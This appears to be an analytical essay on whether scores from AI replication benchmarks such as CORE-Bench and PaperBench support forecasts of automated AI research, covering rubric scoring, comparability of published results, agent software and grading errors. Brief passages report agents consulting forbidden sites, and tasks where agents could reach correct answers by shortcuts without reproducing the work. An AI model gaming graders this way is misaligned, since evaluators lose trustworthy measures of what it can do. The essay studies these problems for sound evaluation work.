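# Extrapolating AI research-engineering ability from replication benchmark scores

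## What replication benchmarks measure and what a forecast from them claims

A replication benchmark tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research papers. An agent here means a language model together with the program that gives it tools (a command line, a file reader, often a web browser), memory and instructions. That program is usually called agent software or a scaffold. Papers make good test material because they describe a method and report its results, so a grader can compare the agent's results with the published ones.

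An agent taking a replication benchmark mostly does research engineering, the practical work of machine learning research: writing code, running and debugging experiments, and checking results. This is why forecasters use the scores. They plot the scores of successive models against release dates and extend the line to estimate roughly when AI systems could do the engineering of AI research or, with a further step in the argument, the research as a whole. How far the forecast can be trusted depends first on what the scores measure.

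### Rerunning code and rebuilding papers

Replication can mean two different tasks. In the easier one, the agent receives a paper's code and data and has to get the code to run. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 270 tasks, three for each of 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right figures in it. At the medium level, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding the software environment. At the hard level, it gets little more than the README file, and must install the libraries, work out the right command, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right.

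GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with CORE-Agent, agent software that Siegel and colleagues had adapted to the benchmark, and 6.7% with AutoGPT, the general-purpose program they had started from. The model was the same in both cases. The adaptation had taken a few days and consisted mainly of hints in the prompt and an automatic check of the answer file. (On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* the maintainers have since declared the benchmark solved.)

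Siegel and colleagues kept only papers whose code they could run themselves in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. Much published work is harder to reproduce. They point out in the launch post *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024) that experts failed to reproduce over a third of the papers in a 2022 machine learning challenge, even though they had the code and data.

The harder task is to rebuild the work from the paper alone. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests this (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The agent must write all the code itself and may not look at the authors' code.

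Both tasks differ from open-ended optimisation, where the agent gets a problem and a score to raise. MLE-bench, a set of competitions from the data science site Kaggle, works this way. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) observe in *RECLAIM* that such a test rewards any solution that scores well, whereas a replication test requires the agent to carry out a prescribed method and reach the reported number. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) made ResearchGym, which is more open-ended, from five published papers. They kept the data, evaluation code and baseline methods but removed each paper's proposed method, so agents had to come up with their own idea for beating the baselines, which a replication task never requires.

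### One PaperBench task, step by step

The 20 papers in PaperBench were spotlight or oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues excluded purely theoretical papers and any whose experiments needed several machines at once, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human subjects. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help with the grading scheme.

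For each task, the agent receives one paper, an addendum in which the original authors clear up ambiguities, and a list of forbidden websites that includes the authors' code repository. It does not see the grading scheme. It works in a container with internet access and one Nvidia A10 graphics processor, and in the launch experiments it had at most 12 hours. It submits a code repository with a script called reproduce.sh, which must run everything needed to regenerate the paper's results. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for the forbidden sites and set the score to zero in 10 of 646 runs.

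When the agent has finished, the evaluators copy the repository to a clean virtual machine and run the script there, so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into a file. The scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that the agents of the time attempted only a small part of the papers' experiments.

Grading follows a rubric, a tree that repeatedly divides the requirement "the paper has been reproduced" into smaller ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. The end points of the tree, 8,316 across the 20 papers, are the graded items, and each gets a pass or a fail. The instructions to the agent illustrate the three types of item with a toy paper that reports that "strawberry" contains three r's. A code item passes if the submission contains a correct program for counting the letter; an execution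 item passes if reproduce.sh runs that program; a result item passes if the output file then shows a 3.

Every item and every branch has a weight for its importance to the paper. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the same rule applies at each level up to the root. Take an invented paper that proposes a new optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters in training, and suppose an agent's submission fares as follows.

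| Branch (weight) | Item (weight) | Type | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (3) | Update rule of the new optimiser (2) | code | pass |
| | Learning-rate schedule (1) | code | pass |
| | Tuning of the standard optimiser for comparison (1) | code | fail |
| Main experiment (5) | Training script for both optimisers (1) | code | pass |
| | Both training runs finish (2) | execution | pass |
| | New optimiser reaches the lower test error (2) | result | fail |
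| Ablation, a rerun with one component removed (2) | Script for the rerun (1) | code | pass |
| | The rerun finishes (1) | execution | fail |
| | Test error rises without the component (2) | result | fail |

The method branch scores (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75, the main experiment (1 + 2)/5 = 0.60 and the ablation 1/4 = 0.25. The root score is (3 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.25)/10 = 0.575, or 57.5%, even though the submission reproduced neither of the paper's two findings. Starace and colleagues gave partial credit so that scores would improve in small steps as agents improve. As a result, a PaperBench score of 57.5% and a CORE-Bench score of 57.5% represent very different achievements.

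In PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant, nobody runs the submission and only the code items count. If we remove the other items from the invented rubric and leave the remaining weights unchanged, the same submission scores 92.5%.

Human experts needed tens of hours of grading per paper, so Starace and colleagues built an LLM judge on OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades each item separately, using the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files, and costs about $66 per submission. To test the judge, they had people grade attempts at five papers and compared the verdicts. The judge reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's passes that the humans confirmed with the share of the humans' passes that the judge found. Agreement was highest on result items (0.94) and lowest on code items (0.72), where agents earned nearly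 all their points.

### The scores at launch

In the main experiment, each model attempted each paper three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, o1 13.2% and GPT-4o 4.1%, while DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini averaged between 2.6% and 6.0%. Claude scored 35.4% on code items, 1.8% on execution items and 0.7% on result items. The models could write a good deal of plausible code but hardly ever got it to produce the paper's numbers.

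Every model except Claude often stopped early, with a message that the job was complete or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a second version of the agent software that removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work one step at a time. With this version, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, reversing their order. On the code-only variant, o1 scored 43.4% with the same software.

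The human comparison used eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning, with three attempts at each of four papers. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours of work, the humans averaged 41.4% and o1 averaged 26.6%. Because the human figure reflects the best of three attempts rather than a typical participant, and covers only three papers, I would not treat it as a fixed "human level". The change in scores over time is perhaps more informative. o1 was ahead at first, gained little after the first hour, and fell behind the humans after about a day. Even the humans passed only 8.9% of the result items.

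Scores have since risen far above these, up to 93.0 in a table that the model developer Qwen published in August 2026, though Qwen used the code-only variant and a different judge.

### Three claims in one forecast

Anyone who extrapolates from these scores to the automation of machine learning research makes three claims: that scores will keep rising, that research-engineering ability will rise with them, and that AI systems will then do machine learning research with little human labour. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes all three in *Automating AI Research*. He reviews the rise in scores on CORE-Bench, MLE-bench and other tests, infers that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering and perhaps all of it, and puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He acknowledges that each benchmark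 has flaws and relies on the trend across all of them.

Each claim needs its own evidence because it can be false even if the others are true. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that scores will reach some high level by a given year, 60% sure that a model with such scores could do a research engineer's job, and 40% sure that, given such models, the research as a whole would be automated by then. The chance that research is automated by that year by this route is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. More data on scores can raise the first figure to nearly 100% but will not change the other two.

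The claim that the score will rise is the most nearly statistical of the forecast's claims. It rests on a run of comparable past scores and a curve that has predicted new ones. Because a percentage must eventually level off, forecasters often work with its logit, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100% into a straight line. A score of 21% has a logit of about −1.3, 50% has 0 and 90% has about 2.2. The curve may level off below 100%, because flawed tasks or flawed grading can lower the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a submission can get. For example, if a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct items and weights are spread evenly, a perfect submission gets 95%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that they no longer separate one model from another, and from then on it yields no trend to extend.

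Whether engineering ability rises with the score depends on what the test measures. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's papers, code or answers in a model's training data, can raise the score without raising ability. The original code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought that the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned from it, but warned that later ones might have. The selection of papers matters too, since an engineer in a laboratory also deals with experiments that need many machines and with instructions that nobody has clarified in an addendum.

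Companies already rely, at least partly, on benchmark scores to judge whether a model matches a human engineer. In its December 2025 system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used a ten-paper subset of PaperBench as one of four tests of whether the model equalled "a performant mid-career research engineer", and concluded that it did not. GPT-5.2-Codex set a new high among OpenAI's models on the PaperBench subset, but it only matched the related GPT-5.2-Thinking at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff, and did worse than the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench. A forecaster looking only at PaperBench would have seen progress that two of the other tests did not show.

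The remaining claim, that machine learning research itself will be automated, goes beyond what replication tasks test. Research includes choosing the question and judging whether a result means anything, while a replication task supplies the question, the method and the expected answer. Clark replies that this missing part may be small. He argues that the field advances mostly by scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer (the architecture behind current language models) come only occasionally. On this view, competent engineers without much originality could still push the field forward, though more slowly. He leaves open how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can yet automate. Evidence on that question has to come from tasks where the agent supplies the idea, so even a high PaperBench score doesn't help answer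 it. ResearchGym does have such tasks, and an agent running GPT-5 improved on the baselines in 1 of 15 evaluations. GPT-5 is an old model by now and the test covers five papers, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

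## Deciding which published scores belong in one series

A series of scores shows a trend only if the test stayed the same. If a developer changes the tasks between two releases, a better model can get a lower score. This happened when OpenAI changed a cybersecurity test in which models attack simulated computer networks. OpenAI publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed 9 of 11 scenarios, or 81.8%. Seven weeks later, for the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added four scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all four and dropped to 9 of 15, or 60%, while GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15, or 80%. Anyone who copied the highest figure from each card would have 81.8% followed by 80% and might conclude that progress had stopped, even though the score on the same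 15 scenarios rose from 60% to 80%.

We know the 60% only because OpenAI also tested the older model on the new scenarios. This suggests that a new PaperBench score belongs in an existing series if an older model, retested under the new conditions, would get roughly its old score.

Forecasters can rarely afford to rerun old models, so they have to compare the conditions developers report: the papers, the graded items, the agent software, the time limit, access to the web, the number of attempts and the judge. If all of these match, the score belongs in the series. If one differs but someone has run the same models under both conditions, the forecaster can estimate a correction and include the score, marked as corrected. Otherwise the score starts a new series. A condition the developer doesn't report counts as unknown, since assuming it stayed the same would defeat the purpose of comparing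 conditions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports scores for the latest versions of older models, and these may differ slightly from the scores at launch. If a forecaster takes a score like this from a newer card and plots it at the model's original release date, the series may show some later improvement too early.

### PaperBench results since launch

The table below lists the launch results, the results from OpenAI's late 2025 system cards, and the highest score in Qwen's August 2026 table.

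| Model | Published | Run by | Version of the test | Reported conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | April 2025 | OpenAI | 20 papers, all items | First agent software, 12 hours, o3-mini judge | 2.6% to 21.0% |
| o1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | OpenAI | 20 papers, all items | Second agent software, 12 hours, o3-mini judge | 24.4%; 16.1% |
| o1 | April 2025 | OpenAI | Code-Dev | Second agent software | 43.4% |
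| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | OpenAI | 10 papers | Single attempt, no browsing | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | OpenAI | 10 papers | Single attempt, no browsing | New high for OpenAI (chart only) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | OpenAI | 10 papers | Single attempt, no browsing | Below GPT-5.2-Codex |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | OpenAI | 10 papers | Single attempt, no browsing | New high for OpenAI (chart only) |
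| Highest in Qwen's table | August 2026 | Qwen | Code-Dev | Judge other than OpenAI's | 93.0% |

The ten-paper results are the closest thing here to a continuing series. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card and the GPT-5.2-Codex card, published a month later, describe the test in the same words. The test uses the PaperBench papers that need less than 10 GB of external data, sets the model to its "Extra High" reasoning effort, turns browsing off and reports the score for a single attempt. Neither description specifies the agent software, the time limit or the judge. OpenAI also gives the scores only as bars in a chart, so a forecaster has to measure the bars and mark the values as approximate.

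Forecasters cannot simply add these scores to the launch series, even if the rubrics for the ten papers are unchanged. Suppose a model averages 50% on the ten papers with small data files and 30% on the other ten, so its score on the full test is 40%. A forecaster who plots a full score for this model and a ten-paper score for an equally good successor would see a false gain of ten points. The bias could go the other way, but papers with little data may well have lighter experiments that an agent can finish more easily. Browsing is another difference, because agents in the launch experiments had internet access. Agents without it cannot look up documentation, but they also cannot find the authors' code by accident.

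### Why Code-Dev scores need their own series

Qwen's 93.0%, by far the highest score in the table, comes from Code-Dev, the code-only variant. It therefore doesn't belong on a curve that starts at 21.0%.

o1 is the one model in the table with scores on both versions. Its scores of 13.2% on the full test and 43.4% on Code-Dev make the gap look like 30 points, but the two runs also used different agent software. With the same software, o1 scored 24.4% on the full test. Of the 30.2 points, then, about 11 came with the change of software and 19 with the change of test.

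o1's scores alone are not enough to determine how to convert Code-Dev scores into full ones. Its full score was 0.56 times its Code-Dev score, and applying that ratio to the newer model's 93.0% gives about 52%. Someone working in logits, as forecasters often do, would instead subtract a constant. o1's logit was −0.27 on Code-Dev and −1.13 on the full test, a difference of about 0.87. Subtracting that from 2.59, the logit of 93.0%, gives 1.72, or about 85%. Both conversions fit o1 exactly, but their estimates for the newer model differ by more than 30 points.

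Testing more models both ways would help, but the relation between the two scores is itself likely to change as agents improve. The invented submission in the previous section scored 92.5% on Code-Dev and 57.5% on the full rubric. With the same code items passed, and so the same Code-Dev score, its full score could range from 37.5% if no execution or result items passed to 92.5% if all of them did. At launch, agents were near the bottom of this kind of range, since even the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed very few execution items. Models that can debug their code until it runs would be much nearer the top, so a conversion fitted to the models of early 2025 would probably understate their full scores.

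Code-Dev scores can still form their own series, which would tell us something about how well models write research code. But o1's 43.4% and Qwen's 93.0% don't belong together in that series under the rule, because different judges graded them. The choice of judge matters a lot for these scores, since OpenAI's judge agreed with human graders least often on code items. If both judges graded the same set of submissions, a forecaster could measure the difference between the judges and perhaps join the two scores.

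### How many points survive

None of the five later results in the table belongs in the launch series, which consists of six models that OpenAI tested with the same software at the same time. Their scores are useful for comparing models released before April 2025 but don't show what happened afterwards. The scores from the second software allow a separate comparison of o1 and Claude, and o1's Code-Dev score doesn't belong in either group.

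Four of the later results, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2-Codex, can form a provisional series on ten papers. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in both cards, which allows a partial check. If its bar is clearly higher or lower in the second chart, something about the test or the model changed between them. Equal heights would make it more likely that the unreported conditions stayed the same, but wouldn't prove it. The series has only four approximate points, all from one developer, in two cards published less than seven weeks apart. A line through them would mostly reflect the differences between a general model and its coding version, and extending it by several years would make little sense.

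Including Qwen's figure would lengthen the record to 16 months, but the test, judge and developer would all change partway through, so a forecaster could not tell how much of the rise came from better models.

### OpenAI's changing tests

OpenAI used PaperBench to assess AI self-improvement, the risk category in which it asks whether a model could do a research engineer's work. These assessments might have produced a longer series, but OpenAI has repeatedly changed the tests in this category.

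| System card | Published | Tests of AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | PaperBench, MLE-bench, OpenAI PRs, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, SWE-Lancer |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | PaperBench, MLE-bench, OpenAI PRs, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | PaperBench, MLE-bench, OpenAI PRs, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
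| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, Internal Research Debugging |
| GPT-5.6 | By 27 June 2026 | Internal Research Debugging, KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Internal Research Debugging, KernelGen 1P, NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite, MLE-Bench Revised |

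The first benchmark OpenAI dropped was SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs. It is missing from the contents of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, which still list PaperBench. PaperBench last appeared in the GPT-5.2-Codex card. OpenAI left it out of the GPT-5.3-Codex card without giving a reason there, and no later card in the table includes it.

That card also reports Monorepo-Bench instead of OpenAI PRs. In both benchmarks, a model has to reproduce code changes in an internal repository, and hidden tests check the result. The descriptions are very similar, but OpenAI does not confirm that the tasks are the same, so under the rule they count as separate series.

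OpenAI reported Monorepo-Bench scores in only three cards. GPT-5.3-Codex performed close to its predecessors, and GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each scored slightly higher than the models they were compared with. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explained that the test was becoming saturated, so the small gains that spring may partly reflect the test's limits. A forecaster who had read them as a slowdown in engineering ability would have had reason to reconsider, particularly because GPT-5.4 Thinking had done much better than the comparison models on MLE-bench at the same time.

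OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and scores on it stayed very low. GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score in the GPT-5.4 card, at 8.33%. The GPT-5.5 card lists GPT-5.3-Codex as the best of three models, at 5.8%, so GPT-5.2-Codex was presumably no longer in the comparison. A forecaster who recorded only the highest score in each card would have seen the best result fall. OpenAI later found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, so the highest achievable score had always been below 100%, which nobody outside OpenAI could have known from the scores.

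Scores from MLE-bench and MLE-Bench Revised have no common unit. Until GPT-5.5, the score was the share of 30 Kaggle competitions in which the model earned at least a bronze medal. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, some of them from 2025 and 2026, and lets the agent submit up to three times to see its result on the hidden test data. OpenAI first generates a set of strong solutions with extra computing power, and a model's score is its percentile rank among them. A score of 60 used to mean medals in 18 competitions, but now means doing better than 60% of the reference solutions on average.

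Two scores may not be comparable even if the benchmark's description has not changed. Internal Research Debugging uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% in April, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 78.05% for Astra. Solving 32 of the 41 bugs would give 78.05%, but no whole number of solved bugs gives 50.5%. The two percentages may therefore be different statistics, such as the share of bugs solved and a median over repeated runs. Comparing models within a single chart would be safer than taking one number from each system card.

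The newer tests also measure something other than replication. In NanoGPT, for example, an agent with one GPU tries to shorten the training of a small language model. Its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves, so the best human solution, at 72.38%, trains the model in a little over a quarter of the original time. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent five hours, half the limit of the full test, to improve an existing model, and measures how much of the gap to a professionally tuned version the agent closes. Both tasks are closer to open-ended optimisation than to rebuilding a paper, so their scores cannot extend a PaperBench series, though they may be better evidence about research engineering. The debugging test depends on OpenAI's internal experiments, so outsiders cannot rerun it to establish whether two scores are comparable.

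### Which results get published

Even perfectly comparable scores can give a false trend if developers decide what to publish after they have seen the results. Suppose two successive models are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The newer model will score higher about half the time. If the developer publishes the comparison only in those cases, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average published gain is

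$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma.$$

With an error of three points, readers would see an average gain of 3.4 points where there was none. A developer can produce the same effect without meaning to hide anything, for instance by running ten tests and announcing the five most impressive results.

OpenAI's system cards include unfavorable results too. OpenAI published GPT-5.2-Codex's weaker MLE-bench result alongside its new high on PaperBench, and reported that GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Companies also have mixed incentives in safety reports, since a high score on a self-improvement test can oblige them to add safeguards. I expect stronger selection in product launch tables, which have a more straightforward purpose.

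The decision to stop using a test is harder to deal with. The last PaperBench result in OpenAI's cards was a new high, and the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, has no published score. If OpenAI dropped the test because scores had stopped separating its models, the published series ends just before its plateau, and a forecaster will extend a rise that was about to level off. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex's score would have a similar effect if the model had done worse. But OpenAI may have found the test too expensive or too slow to run, and then the missing score could lie above or below the trend. GPT-5.3-Codex made no clear gain on either of the two tests that OpenAI kept, so its PaperBench score might have been flat too. This is weak evidence, because the same kinds of test had not shown GPT-5.2-Codex's gain on PaperBench.

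Some missing scores are less worrying. OpenAI left GPT-5.3-Codex out of the MLE-bench results in the GPT-5.4 card because of "infra issues", meaning problems with the computers or software that run the test. If those problems were unrelated to the model's performance, the omission makes the series less precise but doesn't bias it. But long or demanding runs may fail more often, in which case the missing scores could belong disproportionately to certain models.

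Selection also happens within a test. For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI kept the tasks that gave the most information and replaced those that were saturated or gave little. This is sensible, because a task that every model solves, or that none does, doesn't help rank models. But the remaining tasks are those on which recent models differ, so scores on them will tend to rise faster than scores on the original collection. The same thing happens across benchmarks when developers retire those with scores at the top of the scale and drop those with scores that stay near the bottom. A forecaster who looks only at the tests in current use will nearly always find rapid progress, partly because developers have dropped tests that don't show it.

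The best protection is to choose the tests before looking at the scores and keep a row for every major release, even those with no result. The forecaster can then fill each gap with a low and a high value and see whether the conclusion changes. For PaperBench after December 2025, the rows for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra would be blank. Almost any curve could fit four approximate points followed by five blanks.

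## Holding the agent software and the grading fixed

In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard. By 3 December, the same model scored 95% after changes to the agent software and the grading. A forecaster has to hold the software and grading fixed, or at least track them, before reading a series of scores as a trend in model ability.

### The CORE-Bench Hard case

The 42% came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team at Princeton University maintains. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models directly by running them on the benchmark's 45 public tasks with the same two programs, the benchmark's own CORE-Agent and a general-purpose one. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent the team an agent that ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. The model solved 35 of the 45 tasks (78%) with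 Claude Code, up from 19 (42%) with CORE-Agent. The Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run $169, ignoring discounts for cached text, so the gain did not come from spending more.

Carlini had also noticed that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers. The HAL team checked them by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one whose dataset was no longer online. This left Opus 4.5 with 42 of 44 tasks correct, or 95.5%. The number of passes rose by only seven, and the team did not explain the discrepancy. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the team, announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

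The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* has scores for four Claude models with both programs. "High reasoning" means the model could use up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning.

| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 28.89% | 33.33% | 46.67% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.11% | 42.22% | 42.22% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.78% | 44.44% | 62.22% |
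| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.22% | 42.22% | 77.78% (95.5% after the manual check) |

Taking the better CORE-Agent score for each model, as Kapoor did, gives the series 33%, 51%, 44%, 42%. A forecaster who saw only these scores might have concluded that progress had stalled at around half the tasks. With Claude Code, the score drops slightly from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.1 and then rises by 36 points in three months. Each score comes from a single run, and one task is worth 2.2 points, so the small differences mean little.

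No single correction converts one series of scores into the other. Moving to Claude Code raises Sonnet 4's score by 13 points, lowers Opus 4.1's by 9, and raises those of the two 4.5 models by 18 and 36. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found similar reversals in the public results for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. One agent program scored higher than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lower with GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores spanned 29.8 points across nine programs.

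Kapoor offered two guesses about the cause. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

### Common software or the best software for each model

When models run in the same software, a difference between their scores comes from the models or from how well each suits that software. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, therefore runs every model in one program with no model-specific code. Its designers avoid products such as Claude Code because these differ in their tools and retry rules, and because an update can make an old score impossible to reproduce. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues describe such an update to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding software, in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with version 0.122 than with version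 0.130.0, and it produced about a quarter as many tokens with the newer version.

Testing each model with the best software for it shows what a user could get out of that model at the time. This suits a forecast of deployed ability better, since a laboratory that wants to automate its engineering will use whatever works best with its models. But the trend then includes progress in software, and the forecaster has to assume that progress will continue too.

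Older models are also at a disadvantage in such a series if nobody reruns them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that earlier reproducibility studies did not systematically test Claude Code or Codex. Their scores may therefore understate what the models of the time could do. GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the original leaderboard with CORE-Agent, and 84.6% when Nadgir and colleagues ran it in Codex CLI on a corrected version of the benchmark. The tasks differed, and Codex CLI had been in development for months longer. Even so, GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, may have been much closer to solving the benchmark than its original score suggested.

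A model doesn't always do better in its developer's own agent software. METR, a research organisation, measures models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post, argues that much of the recent gain in practical ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR should test models in them. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better than METR's standard software, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard is therefore weak evidence of what Claude Code adds on other tests.

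Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how similarly two programs would rank the same models on the same $n$ tasks. Their measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n + \sigma_{MS}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ the variance in how particular models do on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ the variance in how well particular models suit particular software, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remainder. A value of 1 means that changing the software never changes the ranking. CORE-Bench Hard had the highest value of nine benchmarks, 0.85, while the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web had 0.15.

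Hardy and colleagues' estimate of 0.85 is compatible with the table above, where Opus 4.1 comes first with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. The estimate covers 34 models and settings, many of them far apart in ability, and almost any software will rank a very weak model below a very strong one. The order of the few strongest models is less stable, and these models determine the direction of a forecaster's curve. The formula also has no term for the software's average effect. Software that improved every model equally would leave $\rho$ unchanged, but a forecaster who switched to it halfway through a series would see a jump in scores.

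For these reasons, it makes sense to keep two series of scores, one using a frozen version of common agent software and one using each developer's own software as it stood at the model's release. Whenever the second series switches to new software, rerunning at least one older model with that software shows how much of the next rise in scores is due to the switch.

### Why grading errors surface late

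When Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench, the best agents solved about a fifth of the hard tasks. Many of the failed attempts ended early, often because the agent could not install compatible versions of the required libraries, and those attempts would fail under any grading rule. A grader that rejects correct answers lowers the score only when an agent gives correct answers. If an agent solves a share $a$ of the tasks and the grader wrongly rejects a share $e$ of its correct answers, the reported score is $a(1-e)$. With $e$ at 16%, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks loses about 3 points, and one that solves 95% loses about 15.

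One of the errors came from the rule for numerical answers. Siegel and colleagues had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval,

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the three results, $s$ their standard deviation and $t$ about 4.3. When results vary from run to run, this allows about five standard deviations either way. When all three runs give the same number, $s$ is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only in its last decimal place fails. Other questions were ambiguous, for example where a value appeared rounded in a figure and unrounded in a text file.

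Such errors create a false ceiling if they aren't corrected. Under the old grading, an agent that gave the same answers as Opus 4.5 and also solved its two remaining tasks would have scored 37 out of 45, or 82%, and a forecaster might have mistaken this for a limit of the models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could not score above 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the ceiling may explain part of the slowdown.

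A late grading correction can distort the curve in the other direction if it covers only the newest model. On the HAL leaderboard, Opus 4.5 has a corrected score and Sonnet 4.5 doesn't. Under the old grading, Sonnet 4.5 scores 62.2% and Opus 4.5 scores 77.8%, a gain of 0.75 logits. Plotting the corrected 95.5% for Opus 4.5 after the uncorrected 62.2% for Sonnet 4.5 gives a gain of 2.55 logits, more than three times as large, which will bend any fitted curve upwards.

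The remedy is to regrade every saved run under the new rules, including runs by old models. This is possible for CORE-Bench because HAL offers its run logs for download. Where regrading is impossible, the forecaster should start a new series. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this when it revised its version of SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation reran key models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results. Regraders should check passes as well as failures, because checking only failures can raise the score but not lower it.

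### Shortcuts and the corrected benchmark

Nadgir and colleagues had language models search the agents' logs for correct work that the grader had failed and for passes without a proper reproduction, then checked the flagged cases by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks: seven had grading errors, four could not be solved by any agent, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the right answer without reproducing anything. In one, it could guess the label of a blue line from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colours. In another, it only had to count the rows of a data file.

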